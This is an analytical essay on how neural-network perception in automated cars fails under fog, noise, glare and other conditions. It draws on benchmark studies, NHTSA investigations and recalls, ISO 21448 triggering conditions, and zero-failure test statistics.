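A fall from 0.68 to 0.55 would result if one of the five networks stopped detecting a sign it had rated at 0.65 while the others stayed the same. The failure may therefore be abrupt for one network and look erratic only in the average. It may also have a visible cause, since the ambulance and the tree hide different parts of the sign as the car approaches, and the simulator puts water droplets on the camera. Vassilev and colleagues did not separate these causes from a weakness of the networks.

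These scenarios are illustrations chosen from more than 2,000, and a significant portion of the others went smoothly. The networks were trained on a general set of everyday images, without special training for driving. A limited, qualitative test with a real vehicle also showed that perception worsened in difficult conditions, but it did not establish how often confidence fluctuates on the road.

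To estimate that frequency, experimenters would need to record each object separately, raise the severity in small steps and count how often a detection disappears and returns. They would also need to repeat the test on nearly identical images, like successive frames from a car's camera. A detector can have a smooth average curve and still do badly on this measure, so a developer needs both results to judge whether a condition such as "fog up to this density" describes where the network works.

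## Do perception errors under mild changes lead to dangerous driving?

A detector that misses a pedestrian for a few frames and then detects them again scores badly on a benchmark, but the car may drive exactly as it would have without the error. Under ISO 21448, a perception error matters only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Tracking, sensor fusion, safety margins and the driver each prevent some perception errors from leading to such behaviour, but not others.

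### Between the detector and the brakes

Tracking software links the detections in successive frames, so it can keep track of a pedestrian through a short gap. Suppose it deletes an object only after five missed frames in a row. If the detector misses 10% of frames at random, the chance that it misses any given five in a row is 1 in 100,000. But misses caused by fog or glare are not random, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame usually still hides them in the next. At 30 frames a second, the tracker then deletes the pedestrian after a sixth of a second.

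Flickering detections do more harm when a pedestrian first comes into view. A tracker usually waits for several detections before it accepts a new object, because otherwise the car would brake for every false detection. If the tracker waits for three in a row and the detector finds the pedestrian in 90% of frames, this takes about four frames on average. At 50%, it takes 14 frames, or almost half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 6.5 metres.

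With sensor fusion, the effect of a perception error depends on how the sensors are combined. A car that brakes when either the camera or the radar detects an obstacle will miss few obstacles but will sometimes brake unnecessarily. A car that brakes only when both detect one will brake unnecessarily less often, but fog in front of the camera is enough to stop it from reacting.

A late detection is also harmless if the car still has room to stop. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 83 metres from 100 km/h. If fog shortens the range at which the detector finds a stationary vehicle from 120 metres to 60, the car can still stop in time at 50 km/h in the city, but not at 100 km/h on the motorway.

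In a driver-assistance system, the driver is the last safeguard. Drivers can compensate for a perception error only if they notice it early enough, which is hard when the system gives no sign of trouble.

### Recorded images and simulated roads

Most benchmarks use recorded images, which leave out all of these steps. They also leave out feedback, because the next image in a recording is the same whatever the network decides. On the road, a small steering error changes the next image, and the car may correct the error or drift further. Benchmark scores also give much the same weight to an error on a parked car across the street as to one on a pedestrian in front of the bumper.

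Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 ways of altering images from the literature and kept 32 that leave a valid driving scene. They set five strengths for each, up to the strongest at which they could still understand the picture, so the highest strengths are far from mild.

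In the image test, a network called SegFormer labelled every pixel of computer-generated street scenes. In the driving test, a smaller network called DAVE-2 turned camera images directly into steering and throttle commands on ten roads in each of two simulators. Each alteration had five steps, which gave 50 runs per alteration in each simulator. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road within 200 seconds without leaving its lane.

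| Alteration | Image score (SegFormer) | Successful runs, Udacity simulator | Successful runs, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise reduced SegFormer's score by more than a third but hardly affected the driving. Snow barely changed the score, yet the car left the road in 35 of 50 runs in one simulator. A team that used the image scores to choose conditions for driving tests would have ranked snow near the bottom.

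The image test and the driving test used different networks, so some of the mismatch may come from the networks rather than the type of test. A cleaner experiment would run both tests on the same network. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that tests on recorded images do not adequately reveal failures of the whole system.

The two simulators also disagree. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to how each one models the car's movement, and they also trained a separate copy of DAVE-2 for each. The danger measured in simulated driving therefore also depends on the simulation setup.

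The success rate can also miss poor driving. With Gaussian noise in the Udacity simulator, the car completed 86% of its runs, but a measure of its unsteadiness in the lane during those runs rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained DAVE-2 further on altered images and tested it in the simulator's own weather. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog. It also rose in clear weather, from 64% to 78%, so part of the gain probably came from the additional roads in the training data.

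### A driving model that gives its reasons

Alpamayo R1, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses camera images to plan a car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. It also writes a sentence explaining the plan, for example that the car should slow down because the car ahead is braking. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at NVIDIA, tested the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips. They altered the images in eight ways and compared each planned path with the path the car had really taken and with the path the model planned from the clean images.

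| Condition | Average distance from the real path | Explanation changed | Path deviated by more than "5 m" from the clean plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise typical of a camera chip | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dense fog (visibility about 100 m) | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Darkened images | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
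| Very heavy noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

On average, the model's plans hardly got worse, even in dense fog. But many individual plans changed, and some must have moved closer to the real path while others moved further away. The path deviated from the plan for the clean input by an average of 4.1 m when the model's explanation stayed the same and 21.8 m when it changed. In one typical failure, the model planned to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but with noise added it failed to detect that vehicle and gave the explanation that nothing needed attention.

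By the formula in *Lost in Fog*, the deviation is the square root of the summed squares of the gaps at all 64 points of the path, so it can be much larger than the gap at any single point. If the gap grows evenly with time, a deviation of 5 m means that the two paths are about 1.1 m apart after 6.4 seconds, and a deviation of 21.8 m means about 4.7 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that deviations above 5 m are enough for a car to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but this calculation doesn't support that. The gap may also lie along the road, for instance because the car brakes a little earlier.

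With typical camera noise or light fog, which a driver would scarcely notice, nearly one plan in five changed. However, the model chooses its words partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed, so identical images always give the same answer, but a tiny change in the images can still change which word the model picks. They could have measured this effect by running the clean images with two different seeds. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how many plans changed because of the fog or noise itself.

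None of these plans was used to steer a car. Priyadershi and Frtunikj could not count collisions, and they acknowledge that a larger distance from the real path may partly reflect sensible caution, such as slowing down in fog. The model also takes 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre chip, so the 6.4 seconds covered by each plan would pass before the plan was ready.

### One noise limit for all kinds of driving

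In *When and How Severely*, published in June 2026, the same two researchers used the same data to measure how much noise the model tolerates. They called a noise level safe if it increased the average distance from the real path by less than 15%. They tested levels of 10, 30, 50 and 70, and the highest safe level for all clips together was 50. Four of the six driving scenarios with enough clips, including junctions and stop signals, stayed safe up to 70, while lane keeping and following another vehicle stayed safe only up to 50.

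Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the precision each task needs. Traffic lights stand out even in a noisy picture, while following a car requires a continuous estimate of its distance. A complicated scene is therefore not necessarily more sensitive to noise. The limit was only 30 in clips where the car had to edge slightly to the right, but there were just seven of these, too few to rely on.

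The exact limits are less certain than the explanation. At the highest noise level, the average distance for the classified clips was 2.214 m and the distance limit was 2.209 m, so a difference of half a centimetre determines whether the overall limit is 50 or 70. In repeated resampling of the clips, stop signals reached 70 in only 56% of the samples.

The 15% rule also favours scenarios in which the model is already inaccurate:

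| Scenario | Distance from the real path, clean images | Increase allowed by the 15% rule | Noise limit | Share of changed plans with very large deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Junction | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 | 11.8% |

In *Lost in Fog*, the distance rose by up to 0.36 m at stop signals and by up to 0.34 m behind another vehicle. Of the two, only stop signals pass the 15% test, although the increase in metres was larger there.

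The last column of the table concerns severity. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the deviations of all plans with a changed explanation into six bands, with averages from 5.3 m to 124.2 m, and counted the two highest bands as severe. Plans at stop signals withstand more noise than plans for lane keeping, but when they do change, the change is about four times as likely to be severe. This is partly because the model chooses between stopping and driving on at a signal, and the two choices put the car many metres apart. The bands don't distinguish a needless stop at a green light from running a red light, so the researchers treat them only as a stand-in for danger.

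Among plans with a changed explanation, very heavy noise and strong brightening produced similar average deviations, 23.3 m and 21.0 m. But the change was severe in 7.5% of these plans with noise and 4.9% with brightening. Noise also changed explanations more often, in 52.7% of clips against 31.9%. Together, these rates imply a severe change in about 4% of clips with noise and 1.6% with brightening. ISO defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and a single noise limit includes neither.

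### Tests with real sensors

Euro NCAP, the programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. Each layer changes one aspect of a standard test, in which robots steer a car towards a dummy target at precisely controlled speeds. Some changes concern perception, such as an unusual-looking target, rain, fog, dirt, near darkness, glare or roadside clutter. Others concern the car's reaction, such as replacing the steering robot with a human or slightly altering the target's speed or heading.

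Engineers at the Spanish test company Applus+ IDIADA, with a co-author from Euro NCAP, measured how these layers affect sensors (Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*). They mounted a production camera and a long-range radar on a saloon car, drove it towards car targets on a proving ground, and compared the sensors' output with satellite positions accurate to two centimetres.

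At night, the camera detected the target much less often and judged its distance and speed less accurately. When the target's heading changed, the camera detected it less often at 100 to 150 metres and made larger distance errors at closer range. A modest change of pose therefore affects real cameras as well as results on benchmarks. The radar was almost unaffected in all the tests.

Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating the control software, without buying better sensors. But their proving-ground tests included no fog or rain, because Euro NCAP mostly evaluates the weather layers with data from public roads. Perez and colleagues expect fog and rain to have a significant effect. The tests also measured only what the sensors reported, not whether the car braked.

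In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) examined how lasting damage and dirt, rather than passing weather, affect sensors and vehicle behaviour. They imitated wear with materials such as sandblasted or tinted acrylic for cameras and lidar, and epoxy or body filler for radar, each at three severities. All the materials affected the sensors' signals to some extent. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range.

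The effect on the vehicle varied much more. Some driver-assistance features switched off, some worked less well, and others showed no change. Stowe and colleagues attribute the differences to how each system processes a poor signal and how much its sensors overlap. Switching off is the safest of these outcomes if the driver notices. Reduced performance is the hardest to deal with, because the driver may see no reason to take over.

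### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been investigating this last kind of behaviour in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation began on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports and covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

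The investigation has recorded nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents. Tesla had developed software to detect when camera visibility is poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

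If NHTSA is right, glare caused the camera software to miss the car ahead, and the software meant to detect poor visibility did not warn the driver in time, so the driver had little reason to intervene. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

In its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA notes that drivers may not have known that the conditions exceeded what FSD could handle. The agency asks why a 2024 update changed the warning for degraded cameras from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

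In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe the kinds of reduced visibility that weaken the system, those the system recognises, and those it "cannot recognize". Tesla can answer the last part only for conditions it has already identified. The answers were due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA had published no finding of a defect when it sent the letter.

The nine crashes alone do not give a crash rate. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It has asked for the distance driven each month with FSD, but not for the distance driven in poor visibility, which it would need to compare the risk in fog with the risk on a clear day. The investigation also selects crashes by their visible conditions, so it would not include a crash in which a network lost a pedestrian on a clear afternoon because of slight noise in the image.

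An unnecessary reaction is not always dangerous. On the same day as the letter, NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Two recalls of driverless cars

The robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because of flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car had come to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The car made the wrong decision after perceiving the water correctly, so a perfect score on a flood-detection benchmark would not have prevented the incident.

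Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. These restrictions do not depend on how a car assesses a particular flood when it reaches the water.

In July 2026 Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled the software of 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car had driven into a smoke-obscured fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), it braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under remote guidance. Nobody was hurt. Zoox reviewed its records, found no other event of this kind, and updated the software on 15 July. UL gives a fire with hoses and people in the road as an example of a situation within the scope of UL 4600, so safety engineers had already considered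 this type of scene.

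## Does erratic failure mean that triggering conditions cannot be enumerated?

Glare, smoke and floodwater all have names, so an engineer can put them on a list and test for them. It is harder to list the barely visible changes that make a detector lose a person in an otherwise ordinary picture. Someone who compares the two pictures may see no difference worth naming. This leads to an objection to the whole idea of listing triggering conditions:

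1. A useful list names conditions that people can describe, such as fog in which they can see no further than 100 metres.
2. Whether a neural network fails depends on details of its input that such descriptions leave out.
3. Therefore no useful list separates the inputs that the network handles safely from those that it does not.

Engineers use the list to stage tests, exclude conditions from the operational design domain (ODD) and program the car to recognise the ones it should avoid. They could not do this with a table of pixel values, so the list has to use describable conditions.

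There is also good evidence for the second premise. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, added faint random noise to a street picture and ran the detector YOLOv4 on it. YOLOv4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car below the sign that it had missed in the original. Listing "camera noise" as a triggering condition would not help anyone predict this error, because every camera picture contains some noise. Abrecht and colleagues mention a network that classified a monkey as a person after somebody pasted a guitar onto the picture.

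Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, calls a related problem the "specification paradox". Developers use machine learning because nobody can write down rules for recognising a pedestrian, but if they cannot specify the task, it is unclear how they can specify the conditions in which the network performs it safely.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is about inputs, and ISO 21448 calls for developers to identify conditions. The objection therefore also assumes that a list of triggering conditions is worth having only if it separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. Most replies reject that assumption.

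### A pedestrian in fog

Suppose an experimenter takes one picture of a pedestrian and adds artificial fog at four levels. A detector finds the pedestrian at levels 1, 2 and 4 but not at level 3.

An engineer who tested only levels 1 and 4 would conclude that the detector copes with everything in between. This reasoning works for many physical objects. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes, for example, will also carry 30. For the detector, the reasoning depends on the assumption that more fog never makes detection easier. Under that assumption, only five patterns of results are possible, because the detector either never fails or fails from level 1, 2, 3 or 4 upwards. A pass at level 4 then guarantees a pass at every other level.

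Without the assumption, there are 2⁴, or 16, possible patterns, and passes at levels 1 and 4 still leave four of them. With 20 levels, passes at both ends would leave 2¹⁸, or 262,144.

Testing every level only partly solves the problem, because fog can also have densities between levels 2 and 3, and the results hold only for this picture. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, the detector might find them at level 3 and miss them at level 2. "Fog at level 3" is therefore not the triggering condition, although fog clearly contributes to the failure.

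Real detectors do not always behave like this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* includes a picture of a drone at ten fog densities. The detector found the drone at the two lowest densities, with falling confidence, and missed it at the other eight. Testing only the thinnest and thickest fog would have shown correctly that the detector starts to fail somewhere in between, but not where. This is one picture, and none of the fog experiments described so far measured how often a detector loses an object and finds it again as the fog thickens.

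Gaps in the training data can also cause failures in the middle of a range of conditions. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a vehicle trained on data from dry roads and wet roads. A damp road lies between the two, and the system might arbitrarily treat it as either. In this case, at least, the missing condition has a name, and an engineer who thought of it could collect data for it.

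### Listing the inputs that fail

"Enumerating triggering conditions" could mean listing every kind of condition that can impair perception, such as fog, glare or a new type of vehicle. It could also mean listing every combination of these kinds, or every individual input on which the network fails.

The objection holds if enumeration means listing every failing input. A colour picture with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels per colour can take 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different values, a number with more than seven million digits. Only a tiny share of these pictures look like a street, but there are still far too many of them to test.

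Such a list would also go out of date with every software update. Abrecht and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well but have completely different weaknesses that are not obvious. A developer who retrained the network would have to start the list again.

Finding one failing input does not necessarily reveal a triggering condition either. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss a detector that identifies a pedestrian in one frame and not in the next. They call this an "unknown known" for the model, which has learned to recognise pedestrians but does not do so here. Engineers may not know the cause until they have the frame to analyse. Burton adds that the causes of a network's weaknesses may be so entangled that engineers cannot identify them directly.

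### Listing the kinds of condition

Listing the kinds of condition looks more feasible. As the Japanese carmakers argue, light, infrared and radio signals can go wrong in only a limited number of ways. An engineer could test a few examples of each kind.

This helps only if a network that copes with the tested examples also copes with similar untested ones. Researchers have studied this by training networks on some corruptions and testing them on others. If the networks learned to handle disturbances in general, gaps in a list of triggering conditions would matter little.

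In 2018 the results were discouraging. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort pictures into 16 classes, such as car, dog and bottle. Networks trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion, although the observers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing when tested on uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

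Training on a longer list of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion they tested except uniform noise, and another on every one except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on the eight distortions it had trained on. On the missing one, they were right 11% to 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. The pictures with uniform noise were also grey and low in contrast, so the first network was tested on both a new noise and a new combination of distortions, which may have made its result worse.

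Geirhos and colleagues concluded that developers cannot train on all distortions because the number of distortions is "literally unlimited". However, the people in the experiment had never seen many of these distortions either, and they coped with most of them better than the networks did. Robustness to unlisted disturbances is therefore possible in principle.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found more mixed results. They tested training methods that alter the training pictures, for instance by shifting them, recolouring them or adding noise. Researchers had judged these methods on a standard set of 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built a second set of ten that look different from those 15, and adjusted it so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on both sets.

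| Training method | Errors on the standard corruptions | Errors on the dissimilar corruptions | Advantage over ordinary training, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian (adds noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix (layers several simple alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

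Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on the standard corruptions. On corruptions dissimilar to those, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. A developer who saw only the results for the standard corruptions could not have predicted this difference.

Mintun and colleagues explain the difference by how similar the training alterations are to the corruption. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, so training on such pictures helped against motion blur even though none of them contained it. Changing the colours did not help. Their measure of similarity, based on how a network represents the altered pictures internally, predicted the errors well for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions. Fog was one of the exceptions for another method, AutoAugment, so a developer of driving software could not rely on this measure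 for one of the most important conditions.

Other results are broadly similar. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that networks trained on a few corruptions were mostly robust only to those. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) reports little or even negative transfer from pixel noise to other kinds of corruption, although a mixture of noise types helped against most of them. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026). Further training on blurred pictures raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed its accuracy on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur.

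Gao and colleagues chose two very different corruptions, so their result does not rule out transfer between similar ones. Training on very large and varied sets of images may also help more than training on particular corruptions. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that such training can substantially improve robustness. In the tests by Mintun and colleagues, a large network trained on loosely labelled images did almost as well on the dissimilar corruptions (39.2% errors) as on the standard ones (38.1%). But this training is not always enough on its own. Song and colleagues' fused detector, which builds on a similar network, did far better in artificial rain after it was also trained on that kind of corruption.

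All these experiments except Song and colleagues' used everyday pictures rather than driving scenes, but they still weaken the reply from sensor physics. Physics may supply a complete list of the ways a signal can degrade, but a network may respond differently to degradations of the same type, such as salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise. In *AegisBench*, artificial smoke and dust had similar contrast and optical depth (a measure of how much light they block) but very different effects on the detector. This is evidence against describing haze by its contrast alone. A list could still have separate entries for smoke and dust, but engineers would have to learn from tests that they need both.

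Other conditions have nothing to do with the signal. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. Few engineers would have listed yellow raincoats as a hazard in advance, but once the team had found the pattern, anyone could describe it and add pictures to the training data. Some failures that look erratic may therefore have ordinary causes that nobody has found yet, so they are worth investigating.

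A list of kinds of triggering condition can therefore be long and useful, but developers cannot prove it complete. They can estimate how much its gaps matter. Mintun and colleagues propose splitting corruptions into training and test sets, as is done with images. A developer could leave a few conditions that look unlike the rest out of training and measure how well the network performs under them.

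### Listing the combinations

Even with a complete list of the kinds of triggering condition, developers could not write out every combination. Twelve factors with four levels each already produce more than 16 million.

Some combinations also change what the vehicle should do, and sensor tests do not cover this. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which will be in any respectable training set. If the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross if they intend to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should remain stopped until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow".

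*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, proposes a way to avoid listing combinations. It argues that categories based on examples do not scale. One earlier scheme classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. The paper instead defines a corner case as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero. A rare combination then counts as a corner case whether or not anyone has thought of it, and stops being one when the developer adds enough examples of it to the training set.

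This definition fits the damp road and the yellow raincoat better than the pedestrian in fog. If the training data contained plenty of pedestrians at every fog level, level 3 would not be a corner case, but the detector could still miss the pedestrian there. A measure of how unusual an input is can point to gaps in the training data, but it may not identify failures on inputs that resemble that data.

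### Conditions that raise the error rate

Developers can list fog as a triggering condition without predicting each error in fog, just as doctors list smoking as a cause of lung cancer without being able to say which smokers will fall ill. Listing fog means that the detector fails more often in fog, so the developer should test it there, improve it or restrict its use. On this reading, the objection's second premise is true but does little to show that triggering conditions cannot be enumerated.

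The measurements support this reply for the conditions with the largest effects. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, each of the five detectors lost more than half of its average score at night, but at most 3% in fog. An engineer could therefore have ranked night above fog without knowing why any particular car was missed. Where the average score falls steadily as a condition worsens, the engineer can also set a limit on severity.

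However, the entries have to be specific. In the same fog, the detectors' scores for pedestrians fell by 9% to 13%, even though the fog looked harmless from the average alone.

Listing conditions also helps with training. *TigAug* (2025) describes a tool that alters pictures of traffic lights in listed ways. The alterations lowered the average score of four detectors by 39.8%, and retraining on altered pictures then raised it by 67.5%. If the two averages can be multiplied, retraining restored roughly the original score. Training on artificial fog also improved the drone detector at every fog density, but the detector still failed in the thickest fog, and its score in clear air fell by 9.1%. The transfer experiments suggest that such gains apply mainly to the listed conditions and similar ones.

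The reply has a weakness that no improvement to the list can remove. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 50 in fog, and that 1% of its encounters with pedestrians are in fog. In 100,000 encounters it misses 99 pedestrians in clear weather and 20 in fog. Fog makes a miss 20 times as likely, but about five-sixths of the misses would remain even if the developer eliminated every miss in fog. The list would not cover those remaining misses unless it included clear weather as a triggering condition.

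Neither ISO nor UL claims that a developer's list of triggering conditions will be complete. Madala and Do explain that ISO 21448 and UL 4600 concentrate on showing that unknowns are rare and on learning from those that occur. This answers the objection that the standards require the impossible, but it also makes much of the safety argument depend on the evidence that unknowns are rare, particularly if most failures happen on ordinary days.

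### Using human perception as the limit

Hu and colleagues suggest specifying what the network must tolerate instead of listing where it fails. Under their proposal, a change that does not affect what a person perceives should not affect the network either. A little noise should not change any of a detector's outputs. If a pedestrian moves to the left, the bounding box should move too, but the label should stay "pedestrian".

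To turn this into a requirement, developers use research on human vision to choose image changes that people tolerate. They write each change as a formula, such as adding noise of a given variance, and increase its strength until it would affect human perception. They can find that point with an image-quality metric, a program that estimates how a picture looks to a person. They can then compare the network's output on the original and altered pictures without labeling either.

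If a person can still see the pedestrian at fog level 4, the detector has to find them at levels 1 to 4. Missing them at level 3 violates the requirement, whether or not anyone can explain the failure.

The method depends heavily on who or what judges whether noise is visible. Hu and colleagues used a metric that rated noise in their street picture as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. Pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1, since noise as weak as theirs would vanish in rounding on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A variance of 0.067 then means that pixels typically change by about a quarter of the range from black to white, which anyone would notice. The noise that confused YOLOv4 had a variance of only 0.001, so the error is still troubling, but developers would need a better metric or human observers to set the limit for invisible noise.

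Comparing outputs also measures consistency, not correctness. The car that YOLOv4 found only in the noisy picture counts as a violation, although finding it was an improvement. A pedestrian the detector misses in both pictures does not count as one.

The requirement in principle covers every change that people tolerate, but developers can test only the changes they have written as formulas, so they still need a list, now of formulas. Hu and colleagues leave open how to specify a change of clothes or a shadow that covers part of an object. They also note that testing can reveal violations but cannot prove that there are none. That would need formal verification, a mathematical proof covering the whole range of changes.

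### Catching enough of them

Koopman accepts that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, but writes that "the safety question was never about catching them all". In Koopman's view, developers need to catch enough of them for people to accept the risk from the rest.

This contradicts the assumption behind the objection, but Koopman warns that rare situations can be so numerous that their combined risk is substantial, even though each one is too unlikely to appear in the training data. He compares this to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which will probably not include a grand prize. Judging by the news about robotaxis, he thinks the industry is easily a decade away from catching enough edge cases, if it can be done at all.

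Identifying a condition also does not guarantee a remedy. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. A stopped school bus is easy to describe, and any American engineer would list it. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning, which uses one network for the whole driving task, makes it harder to find the training data that would correct a faulty behavior.

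Koopman's definition of an edge case covers anything under-represented in the training data, and Koopman adds that whenever a vehicle without an equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. The missed pedestrian at fog level 3 would then be an edge case however many foggy pedestrians the network had trained on. To collect more data of the right kind, engineers would have to know what distinguishes that picture from the ones at levels 2 and 4. The objection's second premise is that they often cannot describe the difference. They can still count how often such misses happen.

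## Can testing show that the risk from unlisted conditions is acceptable?

A test driver can record that a car failed to brake for a pedestrian without knowing why. If engineers count a car's failures in ordinary traffic, the count includes unexplained failures and failures in conditions that nobody has listed. ISO 21448 therefore calls for statistics-based testing for unknown scenarios, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes. Annex C of the standard gives example calculations.

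This argument does without a list, but it requires a large number of independent tests that resemble the driving the car will do later.

### How many tests without an error?

Suppose a detector is allowed to miss at most 1% of pedestrians, and it finds all n pedestrians in a test. If the tests are independent, a detector that misses exactly 1% would find all n with probability 0.99ⁿ. For ten pedestrians this is 90%, so a perfect score is very weak evidence that the detector meets the limit. For 299 pedestrians it is just under 5%.

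More generally, let α be the highest acceptable error rate and δ the probability, which the engineers choose, of passing a detector that is worse than α. A test without any errors is long enough if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the engineers need 299 tests. With δ = 0.025 they need 368. Greater certainty therefore takes fairly few extra tests, but a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many. At δ = 0.05, the number of tests needed is roughly 3/α.

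These figures are minimums. If the detector misses one pedestrian, the engineers need 473 tests instead of 299 to support the same claim, and they must have decided before testing to allow one miss.

### From error rates to kilometres

Annex C applies the same reasoning to distance. If A is the accepted number of events per kilometre and the events are independent, the car has to drive at least −ln(δ)/A kilometres without an event. For the emergency brake that may intervene by mistake at most once in 4 million km, the required distance is 12 million km at δ = 0.05.

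According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO does not prescribe a confidence level. They write that ISO's example uses 67% and that raising it to 99% would make the test distance 4.6 times as long. That factor is correct for a starting level of 63%, not 67%. At 63%, the brake would need only 4 million km of testing, and a brake exactly at the limit would pass 37% of the time.

If the car brakes by mistake before the end of the drive, it has failed the test, and the developers cannot extend the drive to make up for it. Betschinske and colleagues explain that an extension would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Good systems can also fail. A system that brakes by mistake half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 12 million km without doing so. For a 90% chance, its rate of mistaken braking would have to be about 1/28 of the limit.

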